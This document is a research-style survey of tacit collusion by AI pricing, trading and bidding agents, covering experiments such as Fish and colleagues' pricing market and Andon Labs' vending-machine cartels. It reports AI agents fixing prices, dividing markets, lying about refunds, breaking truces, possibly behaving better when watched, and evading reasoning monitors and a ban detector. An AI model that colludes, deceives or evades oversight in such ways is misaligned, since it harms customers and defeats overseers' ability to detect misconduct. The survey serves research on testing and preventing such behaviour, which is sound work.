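Fish and colleagues ran this market 21 times with each of two prompts, and each run lasted 300 periods. Both prompts make long-run profit the top priority. One, here called the profit prompt, adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, here called the sales prompt, invites risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

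Prices in the last 50 periods were above the Nash price of 1.47 with both prompts. With the sales prompt, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and sometimes passed the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues tested whether the sales prompt had lowered prices by giving the agents new information. They asked new agents, before they had seen any market data, whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more. All 20 answers were yes with either prompt, so the extra sentence changed what the agents focused on without changing what they knew about demand. This is a problem for regulators, because a careful manager would see nothing to remove from the profit prompt.

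Prices stayed high under several changes to the market, including random shifts in demand and a quality advantage for one seller. They also stayed high when one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the sales prompt. In that pairing, the seller with the sales prompt charged less and earned more, and the seller with the profit prompt charged less than it had against a copy of itself.

In a further variant, both agents' prompts stated that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, such impatience should lower prices. The average price across 12 runs was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the sales prompt on which the variant was based. The agents were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even to play it down, leads the model to write more about it. Whatever the reason,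 a tester cannot set an LLM agent's discount factor by describing it in the prompt.

In February 2026 they repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, compared with a Nash profit of 22.3 and a monopoly profit of 33.75. The price index was therefore about 0.7, but the profit index was 0.43. Two sellers who both charged a steady 1.79 would have earned about 32.5 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, between sellers or over time. GPT-5.2 still kept prices well above the Nash level, but it turned high prices into profit less successfully than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

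Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's value and leave no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 per cent. Each bidder in a perfect cartel would have earned nearly 50 per cent.

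### Worry about price wars

The two prompts also affected the agents' written plans, which more often dealt with keeping prices in a profitable range under the profit prompt and with undercutting under the sales prompt. To test whether such text affects prices or merely accompanies them, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation. They returned a finished run to an earlier period, replaced one agent's notes and had the model choose its price again.

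Fish and colleagues selected three sentences about avoiding price wars from plans that agents had written under the profit prompt. They replaced an agent's plans with each sentence in turn and blanked its insights file so that nothing there would contradict the new plan. They did this for both agents in all 42 runs, at each of periods 2 to 13, which produced 3,024 new prices. On average, these were 0.039 higher than the prices the agents had originally set, or about a twelfth of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The average rise was 0.058 under the sales prompt and 0.020 under the profit prompt. They take the smaller effect as a sign that the profit prompt already inclined agents to avoid price wars.

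Blanking the insights file is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the higher prices. In a companion test, four sentences that recommended undercutting were implanted in the same way, with the same blanking, and prices fell by 0.038. The difference of 0.077 between the two results must come from the content of the sentences.

It is less clear how much of the high price the worry about a price war explains. The test covers periods 2 to 13, whereas the headline prices come from periods 251 to 300. The agents also rarely stated the worry. Only 239 sentences in the 25,200 plans they wrote across the 42 runs mention a price war, so fewer than 1% of the plans can mention one. Implantation shows that the worry raises prices when it is present, but not that it was usually present or that a rival's price cut would have started a war. Testing whether a cut would start a war requires forcing an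 agent to cut its price.

### Agreements in messages

Fish and colleagues gave their agents no way to communicate except through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents also had a private channel. The company, which develops the Claude models, placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game and gave them the same wholesale cost and individual profit goals. By round 3, the agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on price floors. In round 1, one of them had already written that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche.

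When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Competing sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price, so matching suggests collusion only if the shared price stays well above cost, where any seller could have gained by charging a penny less.

Agents may break an agreement they reach in messages. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, ran a vending-machine market in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. In TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself.

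In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran the same market with and without messages to measure what effect the messages had. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks. When a bid is at least as high as an ask, a trade takes place at the price halfway between them. Five sellers each valued a lot of metal at $80, and five buyers each valued one at $100. All ten were LLM agents, and each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The table gives average results for sellers running GPT-4.1.

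| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asks grew more alike over the session. A second model, which scored each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination, also gave them higher scores. Yet they earned less in total. Their average margin over $80 was $10.52, compared with $7.71 for sellers without messages, so their lower profit implies that they completed only a little over half as many trades. The messages helped them hold out for a better price, which buyers often declined to pay. The differences in price and profit are uncertain because the error ranges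 for the two conditions overlap on both measures.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is the midpoint of the two valuations. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let every lot trade. An average of $90.52 is therefore not in itself a sign of harm. Differences between conditions are better evidence of harm than distance from $90.

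In the oversight condition, another LLM agent read the sellers' messages, and the prompt warned that collusion would cost them their licences. If the overseer ever gave its highest score, the program cut all later messages to five characters. The average price fell by more than $4. In the pressure condition, a note purportedly from the chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of each agent's closed trades and would decommission agents with poor margins. Prices rose to about $96, and adding oversight to this condition made almost no difference.

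Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers under pressure collude sooner and more strongly, and that they put profit ahead of avoiding detection. The coordination scores support this, but the prices may have a simpler cause. If management judges an agent by its average price, the agent has a reason to refuse low-priced trades whatever the other sellers do. Putting management's note in only one seller's prompt would help to distinguish obedience to management from coordination between sellers.

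### Dividing the market

Sellers can also coordinate by dividing products between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two firms run by language-model agents, which chose how much of two goods to produce. The price of each good was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the firms' total output of that good. In the main setting, one firm could make good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The agents kept files of plans and insights, saw the last 15 rounds and could not send messages. They played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be.

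If the firms compete, the cheaper producer of each good makes 46.7 units and the other makes 26.7. The price is 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 from the two goods. If each firm instead drops the good it makes at higher cost and becomes the only seller of the other, it makes 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800. Consumer surplus falls to 67 per cent of its level under competition.

In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each good ended up with a single producer, and consumer surplus was 73 per cent of the competitive level. Firms that had left a market never came back. This is striking because a return would have paid at first. Against a monopolist making 60 units, a returning firm would do best to make 20, which would add 200 to its profit in that round. By the same calculation as for the four-seller cartel, the threat of going back to competition deters a return if

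δ ≥ 200/(2,000 − 1,444) ≈ 0.36

The four-seller price cartel needed 0.56. A divided market is easier to sustain here because the firm tempted to enter a rival's market has the higher cost.

Lin and colleagues infer that the agents stayed out of markets they had left because they understood that a return would provoke retaliation, but inertia would produce the same behavior. Fifteen rounds after a firm leaves a market, its table shows only zeros for its own sales there, and the agent may have stopped considering that good. Putting one firm back into the abandoned market would show whether the other retaliates.

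Some specialisation is also innocent when costs differ, because each firm saves money by making what it can produce cheaply. But the agents divided the markets even when the costs were 49 and 50, where that saving is trivial. Lin and colleagues paired six models with copies of themselves and found that many could divide the markets but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers, so market shares alone would have exaggerated the harm.

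### One model advising both sellers

Real competitors may rent the same model, and copies of one model tend to act alike. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them gave a branch of the code the same name. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites a finding that, when they cannot communicate, models from the same family more often converge on the same choice. Similarity does not always help the agents. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the agents all defected at the same moment and lost most of what they would have earned by cooperating. High prices also do not require identical models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes larger models that set a high price and smaller ones that follow it.

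Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse mathematically how a shared model could raise prices if its developer keeps retraining it on the results of its advice. They describe the model with two numbers, its propensity (how strongly it tends to recommend high prices) and its output fidelity (how closely its recommendations follow that tendency).

A calculation using den Boer and colleagues' two-price market shows why fidelity matters. When the two sellers receive unrelated recommendations, a seller earns more on average by charging the low price, so retraining on profits will favour it.

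Now suppose the model leans high in half of all periods and low in the rest, and each seller's recommendation follows the leaning 90 per cent of the time. Both sellers then receive the same advice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of periods. With profits from equal prices weighted by 0.82 and profits from unequal prices by 0.18, the two recommendations earn on average

high price: 0.82 × 0.3375 + 0.18 × 0.1180 = 0.298

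low price: 0.82 × 0.2229 + 0.18 × 0.3679 = 0.249

The results begin to favour the high price at a fidelity of about 81 per cent, although either seller could earn more by ignoring the shared model's advice and undercutting the other. Neither seller needs to threaten the other, because the model leads both to charge high prices at the same time, and retraining attributes the resulting profits to the high price.

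In the full model, the leaning shifts with each round of retraining. Cao and Hu find that below a critical level of fidelity, competition is the only long-run outcome. Above that level, both competition and collusion are stable, and the language model's initial leaning largely determines which one results. Setting a language model up to give reproducible answers, which most firms would regard as good practice, raises fidelity, possibly above the critical level. Cao and Hu add that retraining less often, on larger batches of results, makes collusion more certain once the leaning is high enough. Larger batches smooth out chance runs of low prices that might have moved the model back towards competition.

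This mechanism requires a developer to feed competing sellers' results back into a common model. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' prompts out of the developers' training data, so this mechanism cannot explain the prices their agents set. Any test that holds the model fixed could miss it, however many periods the test runs.

### Training and the vending-machine cartels

Andon Labs' business simulations provide evidence that training changes how readily an agent joins a cartel. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs later saw Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview form cartels and lie about refunds.

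Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, offers a partial explanation. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. It found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and left it out for Opus 4.8. The card also reports that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour discussed in earlier system cards.

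Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published the same day, reports that the model still fixed prices and divided markets, though less often than its predecessors. The deception and power-seeking had disappeared. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether it might be reported for collusion, noted that the simulation did not list price coordination as a breach of the rules, agreed to the scheme and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent.

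The change in training probably contributed to the decline, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Opus 4.8 was also much worse at running a shop. At the highest effort setting, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7, and it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers. An agent that negotiates badly may also organise fewer cartels. A clean test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the business training and one without, and count the cartels each forms.

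The decline did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days later, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models had the same underlying tendency, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share of its emails that sought coordination was more than twice as high, so email volume does not explain the whole difference.

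An agent that joins a cartel may not keep to it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 proposed or joined price coordination and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for its GPT rival and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. The number of cartels formed is therefore a poor measure of how long customers paid more.

Some of these runs come closer to malicious coordination than anything in the pricing experiments. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", so it had reason to know of the prohibition, yet later in the same run it considered proposing price-fixing to a competitor under the name of market stabilisation. However, these models often wrote that they were in a simulation, where no real customer would pay the higher price, and they might be more careful in a real shop. They might also behave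 better in a test than outside it if they expect someone to be checking. In one run, for example, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because doing so was risky and "probably against the rules".

### Why the agents' words do not settle the cause

Agents' written explanations may not show what caused their prices. As a reason for caution, Fish and colleagues report asking ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices. It answered that it would not. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and found that how much a model colludes is separate from how faithfully its written reasoning reflects its pricing. A monitor that only reads the reasoning can therefore miss collusion.

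Implanting a sentence in a model's notes gives stronger evidence than reading the notes, because researchers change the text and record what follows. But that text is part of the next prompt, and Fish and colleagues had already shown that a prompt's wording affects prices. Implanting also does not explain why the model prices high when its notes contain no such sentence. This tendency presumably comes from training, but researchers cannot yet trace such tendencies to particular documents. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may have learned it from published cartel cases and academic papers on collusion. If so, each new case or paper would add to the problem.

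Calvano and colleagues took away Q-learners' record of past prices. With an LLM agent, a tester can do this without retraining by deleting the rival's prices from the table, although the agent could still suspect a price cut if its own sales fell. The tester can also add a ban on collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a plain instruction to avoid collusion, with no advice on how, was followed by much lower prices in most of the pairings tested. An agent that competes when told to was evidently able to compete before, so its earlier prices did not come simply from misunderstanding the market. A ban that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the agent may have ignored it or may never have connected its high price with collusion. *Sticky Collusion* cites an experiment with quantity-setting firms in which a rule that existed only in the prompt proved unreliable.

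## Coordinated exploitation beyond pricing

Sellers who keep prices high are only one kind of group that profits at outsiders' expense. Traders can work together to hold back orders or push up a price, bidders can decline to compete for a job, and fake customers can promote a dishonest shop. A test built around the Nash price would miss all of these, because the agents act differently and their gain appears elsewhere.

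### Trading against people who know less

Economists often study informed trading with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, v. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the sum of all these orders, y, and cannot tell who is informed. A large sum suggests that informed traders are buying, so the market maker sets a price that rises with it:

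p = v̄ + λy

Here v̄ is the asset's average value and λ is the price impact of one unit of orders. An informed trader who orders x units earns (v − p) × x. A trader who orders more earns the margin v − p on more units, but also moves the price towards v, which shrinks the margin for every informed trader.

Suppose there are two informed traders, λ is 0.002, and the asset turns out to be worth 1 more than average. If each maximises its own profit, each buys 167 units, the price rises by 0.67 and each earns about 56. If they maximised their joint profit, each would buy 125 units, the price would rise by only 0.50 and each would earn 62.5. The gain is an eighth, as in the quantity cartel with linear demand, because the arithmetic is the same. Each trader also has the same incentive to deviate, since one that buys 187.5 units while the other stays at 125 earns 70 and cuts the other's profit to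 47.

A cartel of informed traders therefore trades less on what it knows. Prices become less informative, moving half the way to the true value in this example instead of two-thirds. Who loses money depends on who takes the other side of the trades, and in Kyle's original market the noise traders lose. With two informed traders, a perfect cartel leads a market maker who breaks even to raise λ by about 6 per cent, which increases the noise traders' losses by the same proportion.

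### Restraint with and without threats

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders with Q-learners and adds inattentive investors, who ignore news and buy more whenever the price falls below the asset's average value. When there are many such investors, the market maker mainly tries to balance orders and puts less weight on finding the right price.

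Each learner chose among 15 order sizes based on the current value and the last period's price and value. Its table had 46,500 entries, about 14 times as many as in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, continuing each until no learner's strategy had changed for a million periods. Each session took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

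The learners could not see each other's orders, so they could detect cheating only through the price. In the worked example, the greedy trader's extra 62.5 units move the price by 0.125. If noise orders are typically 0.1 units, they move the price by 0.0002, so a jump of 0.125 can only mean that someone bought too much. If noise orders are typically 100 units, they move the price by 0.2, which is enough to hide the cheating. Dou and colleagues compared these two noise levels, with a price impact close to the example's.

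With low noise, two learners reached a profit index of about 0.75, with profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. They had learned a price-trigger strategy, trading cautiously while the price moved moderately with the asset's value and aggressively after it had moved too far. To show this, Dou and colleagues injected an unexpected noise order into the finished sessions. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a learner's usual one had no effect on average, but orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent set off aggressive trading of similar size in the next period and a weaker burst in the period after. Forcing one learner to trade too much had the same result, and both learners' profits then dropped below normal. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the learners' information, the profit index fell to zero.

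The injected order came from a noise trader, so the learners were punishing each other for an order neither had placed. A tester who finds a burst of aggressive trading in a log therefore cannot conclude that one of the learners stopped cooperating just before it.

The learners reached this strategy without any concept of punishment. Large orders earned the most while both were still trading at random, so both first learned to trade aggressively. This earned them little against each other, and the table entries for large orders slowly fell. Through occasional experiments, the learners then found that small orders did better in periods that followed a moderate price movement. Once both traded cautiously in those periods, the price moved moderately again, which led them to keep trading cautiously. Aggressive trading remained the better choice after a large price movement, so the strategy contains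 a threat to trade aggressively whenever the price moves sharply.

With high noise, profits were also well above the competitive level, but the learners did not sustain them by punishing deviations. They did not react to an injected order, and when Dou and colleagues forced one learner to trade aggressively, it profited and the other did not change its behavior. The learners traded cautiously because of a bias in how they learned. If noise traders happen to buy when a learner buys, the price moves against it, and the largest orders lose the most. After some bad luck the learner may stop placing large orders, much as a Q-learning seller can give up on a good price after an early poor result. Good luck can also make a learner overestimate an order's value, but it then keeps placing the order, and further results correct the estimate. Only the underestimates last, and they mostly affect aggressive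 orders. Tran and Yu found the same bias in their own Q-learning traders, which never punished a rival's profitable deviation.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Markets can price assets well even when individual traders are naive, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the traders making independent errors, and copies of the same agent may not.

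A tester can separate the two mechanisms by changing market conditions. More noise lowers profits from price triggers and raises profits from the bias, so the profit index is high at both ends of the noise scale and lower in the middle. A tester who tried only one noise level could miss one of the mechanisms. Traders' patience affects the trigger strategy but has little effect on the bias. With few inattentive investors, the price-trigger strategy does not work at any noise level, because the market maker reads orders closely, informed traders must already be cautious to protect what they know, and noise dominates the price.

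The two mechanisms can give the traders the same profit at different people's expense. The table shows average profits per period in four of Dou and colleagues' simulations. The market maker roughly broke even in all of them.

| Inattentive investors | Typical noise order | Each of the two learners | Inattentive investors' result | Noise traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
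| Many | 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many | 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few | 2 | +0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Coordination causes only part of these losses. In the first row, competing traders would have earned about 49 each from the same investors because they knew more, so coordination accounts for only about 10 of the 108. Measuring the harm from coordination in a trading market therefore requires subtracting what outsiders would have lost anyway.

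Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which Brown counts 322 times in the paper in one form or another. Brown argues that to collude is to make a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent in their own abstract. This is a fair point about the law. Dou and colleagues also concede that the high-noise outcome may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, because it arises from a learning bias. Their own definition requires only that traders earn more than competition allows and that each could gain for one period, at the others' expense, by deviating. But whatever the word used, both mechanisms made prices less informative and trading more costly, and a regulator responsible for market quality would care about that regardless of what the traders intended. Neither outcome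 is malicious coordination, since no operator wanted it.

### Bubbles made in tandem

The Q-learners in that study reacted to past results but did not plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes experiments with learners that also anticipate how their trades will change the market later. The other participants include positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against overpriced assets but can do so only to a limited extent.

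In an invented example of what the planners do, good news raises the value of an asset from 100 to 102. The informed speculators all buy heavily and push the price to 104. Investors who chase rising prices then push it up to 107. The speculators sell to them, and the price falls back to 102. Anyone who bought above 102 and held on has lost money, and much of it has gone to the speculators. The same plan works in reverse with bad news. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) summarises the finding as informed AI speculators coordinating to manipulate positive-feedback investors.

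Dou gives two reasons why this is harder to coordinate than restraint. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to abandon the joint plan, for example by selling before the others do. And if no large bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish whoever spoiled the plan. The planning algorithms still settled on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading was strong. They did so without communicating, using a more elaborate form of price trigger.

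A trading cartel places smaller orders than competitors would, but these speculators place larger ones while the bubble grows. An index of how far traders hold back would therefore make the build-up look like unusually intense competition. The tester needs to compare the price with the asset's true value over the whole episode and add up each group's profits once the speculators have sold.

Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that results like these are quite credible for real markets because AI agents, unlike human subjects, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. This is reasonable for a Q-learner, whose table does not record whether it is being observed, but less so for the LLM agents that wrote about being in a simulation. The argument also does not show that the simulated market resembles the real one. The bubbles depend on strong feedback trading, and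 the trigger strategies depend on low noise and many inattentive investors. Running the agents for longer cannot establish whether a real market meets these conditions.

### Bidders who wait

Bidders who coordinate gain by bidding low when they want to buy something, at the seller's expense, and by bidding high when they compete to do a job, at the expense of whoever pays for it. In both cases one bidder wins each time and all the others have to hold back, although any of them could have won by offering slightly better terms.

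*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studies LLM agents that compete for payouts in repeated Dutch auctions. In a Dutch auction, the terms move step by step in the bidders' favour until one of them accepts. The agents cannot communicate, so they can coordinate only on how long to wait. The study derives an exact threshold for when waiting can last because no bidder would gain by accepting early.

A simplified case shows what such a threshold involves. Suppose n bidders could each do a job for $10 and the platform's offer climbs to at most $20. If they compete, someone accepts just above $10 and nobody earns much. If they all wait for $20 and the platform picks one of them at random, each expects to earn 10/n per auction. A bidder that accepts at $19.99 earns almost $10 for certain, but if the others compete from then on, it earns nothing afterwards. With δ as the weight on the next auction's profit,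 waiting pays if

(10/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two bidders, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Each extra bidder shrinks the share a patient bidder can expect but leaves the reward for accepting early unchanged. Taking turns is harder to sustain than a random draw, because the bidder that has just won waits longest for its next job. With two bidders, taking turns raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.62.

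In the study's simulations, several language models held out for payouts above the competitive level when there were few bidders, and returned to competitive behaviour as the number of bidders grew. Some coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited patiently, in line with the theoretical incentives.

The effect of extra bidders fits the theory, but it would also appear without coordination. Suppose each bidder picked a random payout between $10 and $20 and accepted when the offer reached it. The bidder who picked the lowest payout would set the price, and the lowest pick tends to fall as the number of bidders grows. The average payout would be $13.33 with two bidders, $11.67 with five and $10.91 with ten. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could keep the number of bidders fixed and replace all of them after every auction. Bidders who will never meet again gain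 nothing from patience, so coordinated waiting should stop, while random waiting would continue.

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* concludes that changing a market's structure can do more to restore competition than limiting the agents' capability. For a platform that wants lower payouts, recruiting more bidders works under either explanation.

### Fraud by a group built for it

The traders and bidders discussed so far had no instructions to harm anyone. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulate agents that have such instructions. They extended OASIS, a simulator of social platforms whose users are LLM agents, and filled it with 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious ones. On average, 2 per cent of the agents were active at each step. They ran experiments on online shopping fraud and the spread of misinformation, repeating each one ten times.

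In the shopping experiment, the malicious agents act as sellers, buyers or both. They try to make dishonest sellers look popular and trustworthy, or honest competitors look bad. The fraudulent sellers gain at the expense of misled customers and honest sellers who lose business. The agents must work together because no single account could create the false impression convincingly.

Ren and colleagues compared two ways of organising the group. In the centralised version, a leader watched the group's progress and assigned tasks. In the decentralised version, agents with no leader recognised one another's activity, decided for themselves whether to support it, and shared what they had learned. The study measured harm as the malicious sellers' sales and profit, counting only ordinary users' actions so that the group could not inflate the figure by dealing with itself.

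The decentralised groups did more harm, with higher cumulative sales, revenue and profit. Ren and colleagues think this is because agents without a leader tried more approaches, while agents under one leader came to behave alike. That is plausible, but the main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. A leader that plans badly holds back everyone it directs, so a stronger model in that role might reverse the ranking. The result is still useful to testers because a search for a ringleader or a chain of commands could miss the more damaging group.

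The profit of fraudulent sellers is also an incomplete measure of harm. It leaves out what honest sellers lose, and it treats a sale the same whether the customer received something nearly as good as promised or nothing of value. Comparing two coordinated groups does not show how much coordination itself contributed. The natural benchmark for that is a group of equally dishonest agents that cannot recognise or learn from one another, just as the Nash price is the benchmark in a pricing test.

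The group also adapted to countermeasures. When the platform attached warnings to all malicious content halfway through a run, the fraudulent sellers' profits stopped growing. This was a best case, since a real platform would not identify every item. In the misinformation experiment, agents whose posts carried warnings wrote more new posts and worded them more carefully. Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 inspect the agents' behaviour at intervals and ban those it judged malicious. Its accuracy fell from 94.7 per cent in an early round to 91.3 per cent in the tenth, as the survivors learned to resemble ordinary users. These figures overstate the detector's performance, because with 900 honest users in every 1,000, a detector that never banned anyone would start out 90 per cent accurate. The share of malicious agents caught is more informative, and it also fell over time.

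### When someone arranges the coordination

Most experiments on learning agents test whether coordination emerges on its own. Ren and colleagues instead gave the agents in their simulation a shared malicious goal and a way to recognise one another, so coordination did not need to emerge. An adversarial operator can also set up coordination in any of these markets by choosing the agents, instructing them or paying for their losses.

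Choosing is the least visible of the three. An operator could select among trained groups of traders, like the manager who tries out 20 pricing packages and keeps the one with the widest margins. Dou and colleagues report averages over 1,000 sessions, but an operator needs only one session that produces coordination. The market's records would contain no instruction to coordinate.

The LLM traders that Tran and Yu told to punish aggressive rivals did so quickly, within a test of at most 200 periods. A finding that agents do not coordinate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave under a prompt written to make them coordinate. Changing the agents' behavior may not even require writing their prompt. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a rival shifted the prices that LLM agents set by changing how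 it presented market data, without altering any of the numbers.

Shared ownership and side payments change the problem most, because they remove the need for enforcement. In the Kyle example, a trader that deviates gains about 8 and costs its partner about 16. An operator that owns both accounts would lose about 8 overall, so it has no reason to let either one deviate. It needs no threat of punishment, however impatient the agents are, so the discount-factor thresholds no longer apply. A tester who forced one trader to deviate might see no response from the other and correctly report no punishment, even though the two accounts were a cartel. Separate owners can get the same result with a side payment, since one trader's restraint is worth twice as much to its partner as it costs the trader.

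An operator can also benefit from running agents that lose money. A fake customer spends money so that a dishonest seller can earn more, and a trader might push up a price at a loss because its owner holds the asset in another account. These agents look incompetent rather than harmful if the tester considers only each agent's own profit. The tester has to add up profits across all accounts with a common interest, including accounts outside the simulated market, and directly measure the losses of everyone outside that group.

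Testing for any of this requires a threat model, a statement of what the operator controls, knows and can spend. Ren and colleagues limited their malicious agents to a minority that could not act often enough to be conspicuous, saw only what other users saw, and could not alter the platform or other users' prompts. A test that imitates an adversarial operator in a trading or bidding market needs similar limits and a budget. With unlimited money, an operator could buy the whole supply of almost any asset, and the test would show harm however well the market was designed.

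## Building the test market: how each design choice changes the answer

Most tests of LLM agents copy the market that Fish and colleagues used, in which two copies of one model pursue a long-run goal and see each other's prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that these tests take their results mainly from the final 50 periods. Changing any of these design choices can make the same agents look like a cartel or like competitors.

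Three studies from 2026 varied the design of the test market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan, started from two copies of a mid-sized DeepSeek model and changed one feature at a time, with ten runs per condition. Lee held the prompt fixed and changed which models shared a four-seller market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mostly held the model fixed and changed the program around it, which controls what the agent reads and the form of its answer.

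### The number of sellers

Economists expect coordination to weaken as sellers join a market. Keppo and colleagues tested this with patient sellers and report prices 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

These percentages all use 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, as the competitive price. Under the study's demand formula, adding sellers lowers the Nash price and raises the monopoly price. The table shows the results recalculated with each market's own Nash and monopoly prices.

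| Sellers | Price reached | Nash price | Monopoly price | Reported excess | Excess over own Nash price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price almost exactly. Coordination weakens with more sellers, but the five-seller market is much further from competition than "3 per cent" suggests. Even 15 per cent is a low estimate, because prices in the five-seller runs never settled, and for such runs the study reports only the lowest price any seller charged in the last period.

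The rule for deciding that prices had settled is also harder for large markets to meet. It requires the prices of every pair of sellers to stay within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods in a row. Two sellers form one pair and five form ten, so one seller whose price keeps moving out of that range can stop a high-priced market from counting as settled. Settled prices don't show coordination either, because two sellers who both charge the Nash price also meet the rule.

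Other models coordinate in larger groups. In Lee's four-seller markets, Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the gain from monopoly. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents that chose quantities kept prices above the competitive level, mainly because a few leading firms cut their output. Every firm earned at least its Nash profit, and runs with six firms gave similar results. A two-seller test may therefore exaggerate coordination, but the number of sellers at which coordination disappears depends on the model. A tester should use the number of sellers in the real market, try at least one larger and one smaller number, and recompute both benchmarks each time.

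### Patience

Prompts usually tell the agent to maximise long-run profit. Keppo and colleagues instead wrote a discount factor into the prompt, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for an impatient one. Pairs of patient sellers charged 1.80, and pairs of impatient sellers charged 1.47, the Nash price. Mixed pairs charged an average of 1.62, 10 per cent above Nash.

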